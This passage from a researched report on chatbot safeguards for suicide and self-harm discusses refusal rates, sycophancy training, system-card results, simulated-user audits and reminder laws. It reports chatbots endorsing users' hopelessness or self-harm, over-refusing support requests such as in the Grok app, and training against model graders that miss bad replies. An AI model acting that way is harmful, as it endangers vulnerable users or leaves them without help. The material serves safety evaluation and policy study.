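For the very-high-risk prompts, direct answers were more than five times as common through APIs as in apps. All 743 direct answers through APIs came from three of the six prompts, and 125 of the 138 in apps came from a single prompt. A percentage averaged over 30 prompts can therefore obscure a prompt that a chatbot answers nearly every time.

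The gap between app and API also varied by company. After adjusting for the prompts' risk levels, Cantor and colleagues estimated that direct answers were 29 percentage points more common through the API for Grok, 20 points for Llama, 15 for Claude and about 4 for ChatGPT. For Gemini, direct answers were about 5 points more common in the app. After checking, the researchers concluded that the default filters on Gemini's API did not explain this difference.

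These results suggest that much of the protection in an app comes from layers added on top of the model. Training still had some effect, because direct answers became much rarer at the highest risk level even through APIs. The test can't show which added layer provided the protection. Anthropic and xAI publish their apps' system prompts, but OpenAI and Meta do not, and other protections are harder to see from outside.

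Among direct answers to the high-risk and very-high-risk prompts, 73.9% in apps and 64.4% through APIs mentioned a crisis resource or a mental health professional. The rest gave information without a referral. The test covered only single messages in English that stated the question openly. Companies often change their apps without notice, so the results describe the products as they were in March 2026.

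### A direct answer can be the right one

A response counts as "direct" if it answers the prompt, whether or not the answer is dangerous. One of the medium-risk prompts comes from someone who reports suicidal thoughts and asks for advice. Encouraging them to seek help immediately and giving a crisis line number counts as a direct response. If the chatbot instead apologizes that it can't help with self-harm and provides a link, the response is nondirect, although many clinicians would prefer the direct one.

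Four of the apps answered that prompt directly at least 90% of the time. Grok's app never did in 100 attempts, although the same model answered it every time through the API. Some of the Grok app's replies may still have included a link to help, but it would be wrong to count those 100 replies as a safety success.

The results are easier to interpret when the prompts are sorted by subject. For questions about statistics and policy, 99.4% of responses in apps and 100% through APIs were direct. For requests for support, the figures were 72.4% and 91.2%, and a low rate is more worrying here than a high one. Cantor and colleagues see the main danger in questions about lethality, where 23.9% of responses in apps and 47.7% through APIs were direct. Even in that group, a short factual statement and detailed instructions both count as direct.

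One of the high-risk prompts is about whether suicide can ever be justified, which involves a different harm pathway. A reply that it can would endorse suicide, while a reply explaining why the user should not give up would be an attempt to help. Both replies could count as direct, and neither has to contain information about methods.

### What the 2025 study found

The first study with these prompts appeared in August 2025. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026), McBain and his co-authors collected 9,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. None of the chatbots answered the very-high-risk prompts, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. The odds of a direct answer at low, medium and high risk did not differ significantly from the odds at very low risk.

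In that study, Gemini was by far the least likely to answer, but by March 2026 it answered more often overall than ChatGPT. It is therefore risky to call any company's chatbot strict or permissive based on an old test. The studies used different models, so they don't establish a trend, but the 2026 apps gave some direct answers at a level where the chatbots in the earlier study had given none.

The 2026 apps appear to distinguish intermediate risk, since direct answers fell from 98% at low risk to 71% at medium and 48% at high. But responses varied widely within the medium level, where the apps answered one prompt directly 13% of the time and another 100% of the time. The models may be reacting more to particular words or topics than to the level of danger a clinician would see. Clinicians might also disagree about such prompts.

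### Where to draw the line

Questions about statistics are usually the easiest to handle. Telling a student the national suicide rate gives no practical help with self-harm, but telling them which causes of death are most common begins to reveal something about methods. A chatbot can discuss trends and prevention without adding details that someone could act on.

Questions about medicines are harder to handle because the same fact can protect one person and endanger another. A patient may need to know whether a dose is safe, and a carer may need to know when to call for emergency help. A chatbot that refuses every question mentioning a medicine would leave both without useful guidance. The user's purpose and earlier disclosures matter, but users may not state their purpose truthfully. When the question is urgent, directing the person to emergency or poison services helps whatever their reason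 for asking.

A novelist can write about a character's despair, and about the people left behind, without a technically accurate account of the death. Anthropic's tests class fiction and research as ambiguous cases, along with indirect expressions of distress. In such cases, judging the chatbot's answer, as OpenAI's newer training does, has an advantage over guessing the writer's intention. The chatbot can help with the scene and leave out anything that would work as instructions outside the story.

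A blanket ban looks particularly unwise when users need safety advice. Parents worried about a teenager may want to know what to lock away at home, and answering them requires discussing possible means of self-harm. If the chatbot refuses, it obstructs means restriction, which is the justification for refusing to discuss methods. All five apps in the 2026 test did well on a related prompt, answering every time a user asked how to help a friend who might be suicidal.

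McBain suggests that chatbots might answer questions up to high risk from adults and up to medium risk from children, but never very-high-risk questions from anyone. By that standard, the apps' 48.4% rate of answering high-risk prompts would be acceptable for adults and a serious problem for children. He offers these limits tentatively and cares more about who sets them, preferring an agreed process led by experts to each company deciding for itself. OpenAI already has separate guidance for users under 18 and tells its models to take extra care when discussing suicide and self-harm with them.

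Using the clinicians' levels as a rule would also have problems. The medium level includes people's requests for advice about their own suicidal thoughts, but also practical questions that many parents would not want a chatbot to answer for a 14-year-old. McBain also points out that a series of questions should raise more concern than any one alone. Changing the context around a request has weakened refusals in some tests.

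### The cost of refusing too much

A refusal can leave someone in distress without help, and it wastes a researcher's time when the question is harmless. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Claude 4.5 models rarely refuse harmless questions, as they refused fewer than one in 1,000 benign requests. The models also responded appropriately to 98.6% to 99.3% of single messages with clear risk. However, Anthropic wrote the test messages, and clear-cut examples are easier to handle than the ambiguous messages people often send.

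In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied how language models respond when people disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They gave eight models more than 3,000 social media posts and had another model, GPT-5-nano, judge the responses. Phi-4-mini, a small model, refused or otherwise failed to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B did so with about 10% to 19%, GPT-4o-mini with 3% to 7%, and the others hardly ever.

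A lower refusal rate did not guarantee better answers. When Goel and colleagues labelled the themes in posts from a Reddit forum on suicide, Llama's rate of refusal or non-engagement fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its responses with at least one problem, such as ignoring distress or giving inaccurate information, rose from 55.5% to 71.8%.

Instructions written with clinicians worked much better. They covered how to acknowledge distress, check immediate safety and suggest support, with different guidance for different levels of concern. Problems fell significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons, and refusals also fell in the models that had refused most. This suggests that a company does not have to choose between refusing and answering carelessly. But the judge's checklist probably includes some of the same things as the instructions, and the test used single posts rather than conversations,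 so the improvement could be smaller in everyday use.

One proposed remedy is for the chatbot to ask what the user means before refusing. In interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), users and mental health professionals both wanted clarifying questions and several levels of risk assessment. ChatGPT had redirected one user's conversations about religious practices that mattered to their wellbeing. The professionals noted that a chatbot may misread a troubling request, whereas a clinician would explore the need behind it.

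For illicit requests in general, OpenAI's October 2025 rules tell the model not to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to comply. They also tell it to usually assume good intentions when the intent is unclear and nothing else rules out an answer. Users can easily give a false reason, so their answer to a clarifying question is a poor basis for releasing dangerous details, though it can still help a chatbot decide how to support them. Whatever reason a person gives, the chatbot can withhold the details and ask whether they are safe.

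### What refusal cannot do

Even a perfect refusal doesn't change the user's wish to die. Someone who believes that their family would be better off without them still believes it after the chatbot declines to discuss methods. This is especially important because Coppersmith and colleagues found that the desire to die tends to outlast the intent to act on it. A refusal might help someone get through a short period of danger, but they may need other help afterward.

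A chatbot that refuses to give information about methods can still make matters worse in its next reply. OpenAI's rules tell the model to stay in the conversation after refusing and help the user feel heard. If the model then agrees that the user's situation is hopeless, it advances the endorsement pathway even though it has blocked the method-information pathway.

Refusal also does not change the user's relationship with the chatbot, except perhaps when the user feels rejected. Someone who has stopped confiding in friends can be refused information about methods and return to the same chatbot the next evening.

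## Training models not to endorse suicidal thoughts or plans

Anti-affirmation training teaches a model not to endorse a wish or plan to die, or confirm beliefs that support that wish, such as the belief that nothing will ever improve. This is harder to teach than refusing to provide suicide methods, because dangerous practical details are usually recognisable, but an endorsement may be a single sympathetic sentence that would be harmless, even welcome, in a conversation about a bad week at work.

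### How training on approval produces agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. Much of it probably comes from preference training, which companies use to make chatbots pleasant to use. People read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which reply people would pick. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that the reward model scores its replies higher.

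People tend to like agreement, so it earns reward whether or not the user is right, and even a mild preference for it can make a chatbot much more likely to agree. Suppose raters pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 60% of the time. In the usual formula, the chance of picking reply A over reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the replies' rewards, so a 60% preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.4. The developer trains the chatbot to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. At the best trade-off, the odds of agreeing grow by a factor of e^(0.4/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a chatbot that used to agree half the time ends up agreeing about 98% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training also rewards many other things.

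Raters also judge a reply when they read it, before its effects over the following weeks are known. Someone in despair may prefer a reply that confirms the despair because it makes them feel understood. Training on these ratings does not by itself distinguish a user who is right that their boss is unfair from one who is wrong that they are a burden.

Using expert raters does not fully solve this. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues analysed 18,685 comparisons in which 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries judged the outputs of 13 clinical models. Clinicians also scored outputs against a checklist on which negative marks meant unsafe, misleading or inadequate content. Their preferences diverged from their safety ratings. The study concerns medicine in general, so it is only indirect evidence about suicide, but a company can't assume that the reply clinicians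 prefer is the safer one.

### Acknowledging pain, agreeing and approving

Suppose a user has lost a job and a marriage in the same year and writes, "I've tried everything. It's never going to get better." A chatbot could answer that a year like that would wear anyone down, then ask whether the user has been thinking about suicide. This acknowledges the pain without agreeing that things will never get better. Judd, Vaz and colleagues, in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, cite research that asking about suicide in clinical settings does not bring on suicidal thoughts and may reduce them.

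The chatbot could instead answer that, after so many attempts, the user is probably right. That reply agrees that life is hopeless, a prediction the chatbot has no grounds to make, even though it may sound respectful or honest and doesn't mention death. If the user then writes that they have decided to die and feel calm about it, a reply that admires the calm approves the plan. The earlier agreement makes it harder for the chatbot to object, because the user can fairly ask why it opposes the plan after agreeing that life is hopeless.

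Acknowledging a feeling and endorsing a belief can differ by only a few words. "It makes sense that you feel hopeless" describes a feeling, while "it makes sense to have given up hope" endorses a judgement about the future. A filter that looks for dangerous words would not distinguish them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports that in testing the model sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief or help regulate difficult emotions. It also sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. These remarks always came in replies that discouraged self-harm and pointed to human support, but Anthropic considers them undesirable regardless of what else the reply says.

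Honesty and caution conflict when a user says that self-injury brings relief. Some people who injure themselves do feel relief afterwards, and a flat denial would show them that the chatbot doesn't understand. The chatbot can ask what the person was feeling beforehand without confirming the claim. This is a fairly delicate skill, and a model does not learn it from a rule against "encouraging self-harm".

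A chatbot may also endorse a plan because it fails to recognise that the plan is suicidal. Zuromski and colleagues describe a study in which a researcher posed as a teenage girl who wanted to join her "AI friends in eternity", and 30% of the chatbots tested supported the wish. Training a model to resist agreement will not help much in such cases unless the model also learns to recognise euphemisms for suicide.

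### From written rules to trained habits

Training starts with rules, and OpenAI's published rules forbid the model to encourage self-harm, as noted in the discussion of method refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. Anthropic trains Claude towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. It also trains every Claude model to respond to distress with empathy while pointing the user to helplines, professionals, friends or family. Its separate protocol on suicide and self-harm states that Claude is not intended to provide diagnoses or therapy.

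Rules this general don't specify how to word most difficult replies, so developers add examples. Clinicians draft good replies to difficult messages, and the developer trains the model to make those replies more likely. This teaches tone as well as content. A useful set of examples would include near misses, such as a warm reply that slips into agreeing with the user's suicidal thoughts, paired with an equally warm reply that doesn't. Without these, the model may learn only to use a solemn tone and give a phone number when a user mentions suicide.

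Next, the developer uses preference training, the same procedure that produces sycophancy, to reduce it. Raters follow the written rules instead of their own taste, so they pick the reply that doesn't confirm the user's hopelessness, even if the other is more soothing. Training then no longer favors agreement in these conversations. How broadly the model applies what it learned depends on the examples. It may stop agreeing with "I want to die" but still agree with "nobody would notice if I left", because the second sentence resembles thousands of ordinary complaints.

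People cannot read enough replies to guide the whole process, so companies use models as graders. When OpenAI tested its October 2025 update to GPT-5, model graders checked replies for content that the company's policies disallow. The main measure for GPT-6 Astra's difficult conversations works similarly. Such a grader can catch a reply that endorses suicidal thoughts or plans, but it can also pass one that is curt or useless. If a developer uses graders to supply rewards during training, the model can learn to give the kinds of bad replies that the graders miss.

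The last step, routing conversations that show acute distress to slower reasoning models, happens while people are using the product. This may come too late to prevent endorsement. Users often express hopelessness long before they mention death, and the ordinary model may have agreed several times that their situation is hopeless before a risk detector reacts. OpenAI now also has a system called safety context that combines warning signs from across conversations. It should help with users who reveal their situation gradually.

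Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al. (2026) evaluated how language models handle mental health crises and concluded that alignment and safety engineering are central to reliable replies, more so than the model's size or whether it is open.

### What the developers' own tests show

Anthropic tests Claude models on single messages and whole conversations. For the conversations, its policy experts describe a user's personality, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. A conversation counts as a success only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. The table gives results from the September 2026 system card, with Anthropic's margins of error for the conversations.

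| Model | Single messages, API | Single messages, Claude app | Whole conversations, API | Whole conversations, Claude app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 100% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Opus 5 | 99.3% | 100% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 99.8% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Fable 5 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 58% (± 14) | 100% |

The single-message scores are close to perfect, but they provide little evidence about whether a model endorses suicidal thoughts or plans. Anthropic describes those messages as requests that could facilitate suicide or self-harm, so a model can score well largely by refusing to help. In the conversations, a model's sympathy can more easily turn into agreement.

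Some of the drop occurs because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If a model had a 99.3% chance of replying well each time, and its errors were independent, it would get through ten replies without a mistake about 93% of the time. On the same assumption, a 60% success rate over ten replies corresponds to about 95% per reply. Each reply must therefore be harder to get right, on average, in the conversations than in the single-prompt tests, either because the simulated users are more difficult or because the model gets worse as the conversation goes on. The table doesn't show which explanation is correct.

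The API results also can't rank the models, because their margins of error overlap so much that the difference between Opus 5's 69% and Fable 5's 58% may be due to chance. The gap between the API and the app is much clearer. For Fable 5.1, the app's system prompt raised the success rate from 60% to 94%. Before launch, Anthropic added an instruction that steers Claude away from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user does so first. The instruction only partly fixed the problem, and only in the app.

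The average score also hides changes in specific behaviors. It rose from 54% for Mythos 5 to 60% for the newer model, a difference well within the margin of error. But the newer model more often asked users directly about suicidal thoughts and distinguished those thoughts from urges to self-injure without wanting to die. It also suggested substitutes for self-harm less often, which Anthropic counts as progress because clinicians dispute their value.

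OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. It runs these tests with and without safety context, and reports significant gains on all of them. On separate tests for users under 18, Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on self-harm and emotional reliance. Many of OpenAI's tests use cases that its earlier models handled badly, so the failure rates on those tests don't describe ordinary use. OpenAI's rates also can't be compared with Anthropic's, because the two companies choose different conversations and apply different standards.

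Older results show that one update can improve some safety scores much more than others. Between August and October 2025, OpenAI raised GPT-5's score on unhealthy emotional reliance from 50.7% to 97.6%, while its score on expressions of self-harm intent rose from 87.4% to 93.3%. The second score had less room to improve, but reporting only the average of the two would still have hidden how much the gains differed.

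### Warm replies that experts mark down

Models have had trouble distinguishing replies that sound supportive from replies that are clinically appropriate. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, used a questionnaire that trainers give to mental health professionals. It contains 24 remarks by imagined patients, each followed by two possible replies from a clinician. The respondent scores each reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate), and the researchers compare the scores with those of a panel of specialists in the study of suicide.

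In mid-2024 the team gave the questionnaire to ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On average, all three scored the replies higher than the experts did, ChatGPT by 0.86 points, Gemini by 0.73 and Claude by 0.61. ChatGPT scored 40 of the 48 replies higher than the experts did. The models still put the replies in roughly the right order, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.96. Claude's overall result was better than those of several groups of trained professionals in earlier studies.

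That study shows that chatbots overrate replies, but not that they favor warm ones in particular. A later study that Zuromski and colleagues review used the same kind of test and found that chatbots consistently overrated replies that sounded warm or validating, including replies that experts considered clinically inappropriate.

Both groups of authors point out that judging a reply is a different task from writing one. The result may matter more for models that grade replies than for models that write them. A developer who asks a model to score replies about suicide without detailed instructions could end up rewarding bad answers written in a kind tone. Giving the grader written rules and checking its scores against clinicians' scores should both reduce the problem. The 2024 models had neither, only the questionnaire's standard instructions.

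### An audit with simulated vulnerable users

SIM-VAIL is the most detailed test of how a chatbot's agreement does harm in conversation. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. They built it to look for what they call vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops, in which a chatbot's replies look supportive one at a time but repeatedly strengthen the thinking that keeps the user unwell. For example, someone with depression might seek confirmation that they are worthless, receive some, and come back for more.

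The researchers defined five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) and six things a user might want, such as confirmation of a belief, permission for a risky act or praise for an extreme state of mind. Pairing each vulnerability with each want gave 30 kinds of user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each kind in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Its instructions were to stay in character and look for ways to draw out an unsafe reply. Each conversation ended when Sonnet 4.5 judged that it had succeeded, or after ten exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation as a whole, and Sonnet 4.5 scored the individual exchanges, both from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

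The audit is especially useful here because its simulated users could not ask for step-by-step instructions for self-harm. A chatbot therefore could not do well simply by refusing such requests, and most of the harm had to come from what it confirmed, encouraged or failed to question.

Concerning chatbot behaviour was widespread. It was worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, where agreement could feed delusional beliefs, and intermediate with those who had depression. The user's aim also made a large difference. When simulated users with depression sought to glorify their suffering, the chatbots' replies moved towards enabling self-harm. Psychologically healthy simulated users with the same six aims drew much less concerning behaviour from the same chatbots. Scores for sycophancy, reinforcement of harmful beliefs and help with risky acts tended to rise together. This would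 fit with agreement being a common cause, but a judge that scores a conversation badly on one measure may also score it badly on the others.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 for concerning behaviour, close to the minimum. GPT-5 was next at 3.02, and Grok 4 was the worst. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Because Claude models played the users and judged the results, the researchers repeated Sonnet 4.5's test with GPT-5 in both roles, and its score rose to 1.9. That is still below every other chatbot's original score, but the researchers did not retest the others with GPT-5, so the comparison is not entirely fair. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers tested them through APIs, without the apps' own protections.

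Twenty-seven clinicians supplied 488 ratings of individual exchanges. Their scores for concerning behaviour correlated at 0.49 with those of the model used as an automated judge, and at 0.41 with one another's. The judge is therefore about as reliable as another clinician, but clinicians do not fully agree on which replies are concerning, and automation cannot resolve that disagreement.

The simulated users were also meant to cause failures. The results show that these chatbots could harmfully agree with a vulnerable person, and roughly what kind of person, but not how often this happens with real users.

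### Why long conversations are harder

Across the SIM-VAIL conversations, concerning behaviour increased with each exchange. The rise was steep for mania and psychosis and more gradual for depression. Zuromski and colleagues cite another study in which unsafe content increased as a conversation went on.

This could happen in at least two ways. The user may push harder, as SIM-VAIL instructed its simulated users to do. The chatbot's earlier agreement may also make later agreement more likely. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of everything before it, so once it has agreed that the user's life is hopeless, agreeing again fits the conversation better than suddenly objecting.

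Weilnhammer and colleagues tested both explanations by changing one message and letting the chatbot continue. In each of 482 conversations, they found the first reply that scored 7 or more on a ten-point scale of concerning behaviour. When they replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer one, the chatbot's reply became much less concerning. In a second experiment, they replaced the concerning reply itself with a safer one. The chatbot's next replies improved too, and the difference was still there five exchanges later, but it averaged only about 0.4 points, which was not enough to return the conversation to where it began.

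This suggests that training should include conversations that have already gone wrong. Developers now test models on such conversations. By late 2025, OpenAI was using very long ones containing undesirable replies from its older models to see how a newer model would continue. A model trained only on fresh conversations may never have learned to retract something it said. Retracting an endorsement is awkward because the chatbot must contradict both the user and its own earlier reply, but failing to do so leaves the endorsement in place.

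Safeguards can also weaken without the model agreeing with the user. Judd and colleagues had 43 practising therapists and trainees play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an openly published model. Each message introduced one more risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness or a past attempt. The participants marked whether each of 829 replies named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, gave a specific resource and invited further discussion. As the risk factors accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the client to keep talking. It also often failed to name the risk.

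Each message added another risk factor, so the study can't show whether the model withdrew because the conversation was long or because the client seemed to be in more danger. The study also tested only one model, released in April 2025, which few members of the public use. But a test for endorsement would miss the failure of withdrawal, because as a model says less, it also endorses less.

### Does less agreement mean colder replies?

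The main objection to anti-affirmation training is that it could discourage people from talking about suicide. People often turn to chatbots because they don't expect to be stigmatised. If a chatbot becomes distant when someone mentions suicide, the person may take it as rejection and stop talking, and may be slower to tell anybody else. BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* that safety training can work against treatment. Part of their evaluation covers prolonged exposure, a therapy in which patients deliberately return to distressing memories. A chatbot that strongly tends to soothe people or change the subject would be poorly suited to that work. Most people who confide in a general-purpose assistant aren't in this kind of therapy, but they may also need to stay with a painful subject for longer than a cautious model allows.

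If users say they value honesty above warmth, companies have some reason to think that users will put up with disagreement, but this is not evidence that a person in crisis will keep talking after a chatbot disagrees with them. Someone answering a survey on an ordinary afternoon is in a different state from someone who can't see a reason to live. People also reward agreement when they get it, which is why sycophancy exists.

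Warmth and agreement are separate, and a model can learn one without the other. Telling a user that a terrible year would wear anyone down is at least as warm as telling them they are right to give up. Some evidence suggests that training and instructions can teach models this distinction. The clinician-written instructions that Goel and colleagues tested reduced problems in replies and also reduced refusals in the models that had refused most. Anthropic's newer model refused none of the harmless questions about suicide and self-harm in its API test, and it asked about suicidal thoughts more often than the previous model. Neither result measures whether real users disclose more or less, which is the point in dispute. A developer could find out by comparing what users say after each kind of reply, with care over consent and safety.

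Until someone does, the objection is a good argument against training that only penalises bad replies, because a model trained that way learns to avoid penalties by saying nothing. If training also rewards asking questions, listening and staying in the conversation, there is less reason to expect cold replies.

Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that making a chatbot more empathetic to reduce openly harmful replies could increase users' emotional dependence on it. Zuromski and colleagues worry that teenagers may feel the chatbot is enough help and put off telling a parent or a professional. Training a chatbot not to endorse suicidal thoughts can stop it from agreeing that a user's family would be better off without them, but it doesn't get the user to talk to their family.

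## Session limits and break reminders

Some safeguards act on how long, how often, or at what time of day people use a chatbot, regardless of what it writes. An app may suggest a break, close at bedtime, or stop under-18s from chatting altogether. Most of these measures target dependence. How much they can reduce self-harm depends on whether the time spent chatting is itself harmful.

### Heavy use, attachment and lost contact

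Heavy chatbot use often occurs alongside attachment to the chatbot and loss of human contact, but a timer detects only heavy use. A student can spend four hours a day using a chatbot for coursework without becoming attached to it. Someone who talks to one for twenty minutes each night may have stopped confiding in other people.

Much of the discussion starts from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The 981 participants used ChatGPT daily. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than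 those given a free choice, but tended to be less emotionally dependent.

The trial's best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, whichever version they had. This doesn't show that time limits would help, because the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. Lonely people may have talked more. Participants also averaged only about five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about sessions that last for hours.

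In a later trial, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano had 183 people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran trials with 3,532 people and varied how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people came to enjoy the relationship-seeking versions less, yet these versions produced growing signs of attachment and made people keener on future AI companionship. If a chatbot's manner creates attachment, training it to behave differently may reduce attachment more than a timer would.

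None of these trials measured self-harm. The nearest evidence on heavy use comes from other media. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health in US Youths* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) followed 4,285 American children for several years. Those whose use of phones or social media was or became compulsive had a higher risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict either.

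Isolation has a much longer research record. Van Orden and colleagues call it arguably the strongest and most reliable predictor of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. For chatbots, the evidence is mostly clinical observation. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026), a viewpoint from a team led at King's College London, describes users who sleep badly, withdraw from people and narrow their attention to the chatbot, even when it writes nothing overtly unsafe. It also cites surveys that suggest a link between the amount of use and poor mental health.

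Lost human contact has the best-supported link to suicide, compulsive use has some support, and hours of use have the least. Attachment to a chatbot is the hardest to rank because no trial has tracked its effect on self-harm, and theories of suicide differ on whether such a bond could protect someone. A session limit directly targets hours of use, so it can help only if fewer hours lead to less compulsive use or more human contact.

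### What each device interrupts

A break reminder interrupts an absorbed user who would otherwise carry on without thinking about it. The interruption lasts a few seconds, and then the user can dismiss the reminder. OpenAI says its teen version includes reminders that encourage teenagers to step away, but does not say how often they appear.

Reminders that a chatbot is not human are meant to reduce users' attachment to it. They rest on the assumption that people bond with a chatbot partly because they forget what it is. OpenAI also uses cues that identify ChatGPT as AI, and its rules for users under 18 prohibit the model from implying that it has feelings or consciousness.

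A chatbot's messages can contradict a label at the edge of the screen and weaken its effect. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, testers from Common Sense Media found that the teen version still mimicked feelings, saying it was glad the user had told it something and was concerned about them.

Quiet hours close the app at times a parent chooses. They are the only one of these measures aimed at night use, when the chatbot may be keeping a teenager from sleeping and nobody else in the house is awake to talk to. They work only on linked accounts, and the teenager may have other apps to use instead.

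A turn cap limits the number of exchanges in one conversation. Microsoft introduced the best-known example in February 2023, after its new Bing chatbot produced disturbing messages late in a long conversation with a journalist. Microsoft acknowledged that long sessions were more likely to drift from the intended tone, and the cap was mainly meant to address this rather than dependence. It temporarily limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, and Microsoft then raised the limits in stages. Users had to start afresh after each session.

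For self-harm, a turn cap mainly addresses endorsement, because a new conversation removes earlier agreement that might prompt more, unless a memory feature carries it over. The case for a cap weakens as models become more stable over long conversations. Morrin describes an OpenAI test of 40-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew, while the October version stayed more stable. A turn cap also does almost nothing to limit total use, because a user can open a new conversation as soon as the old one ends.

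Hard time limits lock users out once their allotted time is up. Unlike reminders, they don't depend on the user choosing to stop, but they don't make the permitted time any safer. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California's Adam's Law will impose time limits for minors.

Character.AI imposed the strictest limits, ending open-ended chat for minors in November 2025. Before the cutoff, it capped their use at two hours a day and planned to keep lowering the cap. Ending the chat stops the product from contributing to any of the three harm pathways, provided the company can tell which users are minors. But the ban can't bring back friends a teenager has stopped seeing, and suddenly losing a companion can itself be dangerous.

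### The reminder rules in California, New York and China

The three best-known reminder laws differ in whom they cover and what the reminder must tell them. News summaries tend to blur the differences.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across repeated conversations. An operator that knows a user is a minor must by default show a clear notice at least every three hours during a continuing interaction, reminding the user to take a break and that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human. The bill requires no timed reminders for adults. An operator must tell an adult that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human.

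An earlier version of the bill went further, according to *SB 243*, a California Assembly committee analysis. It would have required operators to remind every user that the chatbot is not human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. It would also have required operators to take reasonable steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more. The enacted law omits this second requirement, which addressed a cause of compulsive use.

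New York's rule, in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), applies to users of any age. The operator must give notice at the beginning of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours while it continues. The notice states that the user is not communicating with a human, but it need not suggest a break. According to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, the law took effect on 5 November 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

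China's rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction, but exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education unless they involve such interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the law firm's full Japanese translation, shows that Article 18 contains two separate duties. Each time a user passes two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind them to watch the time, in the conversation or a pop-up. When a provider finds that a user tends towards excessive dependence, it must also remind them prominently that the content comes from AI.

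Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), an English summary, lists both duties as responses to signs of dependence, which would limit the two-hour reminder to users who already show a problem. The full text of the rules does not put that condition on the reminder.

| Rule | Users covered | When a timed reminder is due | Required content | Reminders in six separate 40-minute sessions on one day |
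|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Users the operator knows are minors | At least every three hours of a continuing interaction | Take a break; the chatbot is not human | None |
| New York | All users | At the start, at most once a day, then at least every three hours | The user is not communicating with a human | One, at the start |
| China, Article 18 | All users of emotional-interaction services | Each time continuous use passes two hours | Watch the time spent | None |

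The Chinese rules address dependence with more than timed reminders. Providers may not aim to replace social contact or foster addiction, and they may not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Providers also may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. Other services must offer a minors' mode with settings for time limits and regular reminders of reality. When any user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not keep talking to hold them there. This duty applies at the moment a user tries to leave, which may not coincide with a reminder two hours into the conversation.

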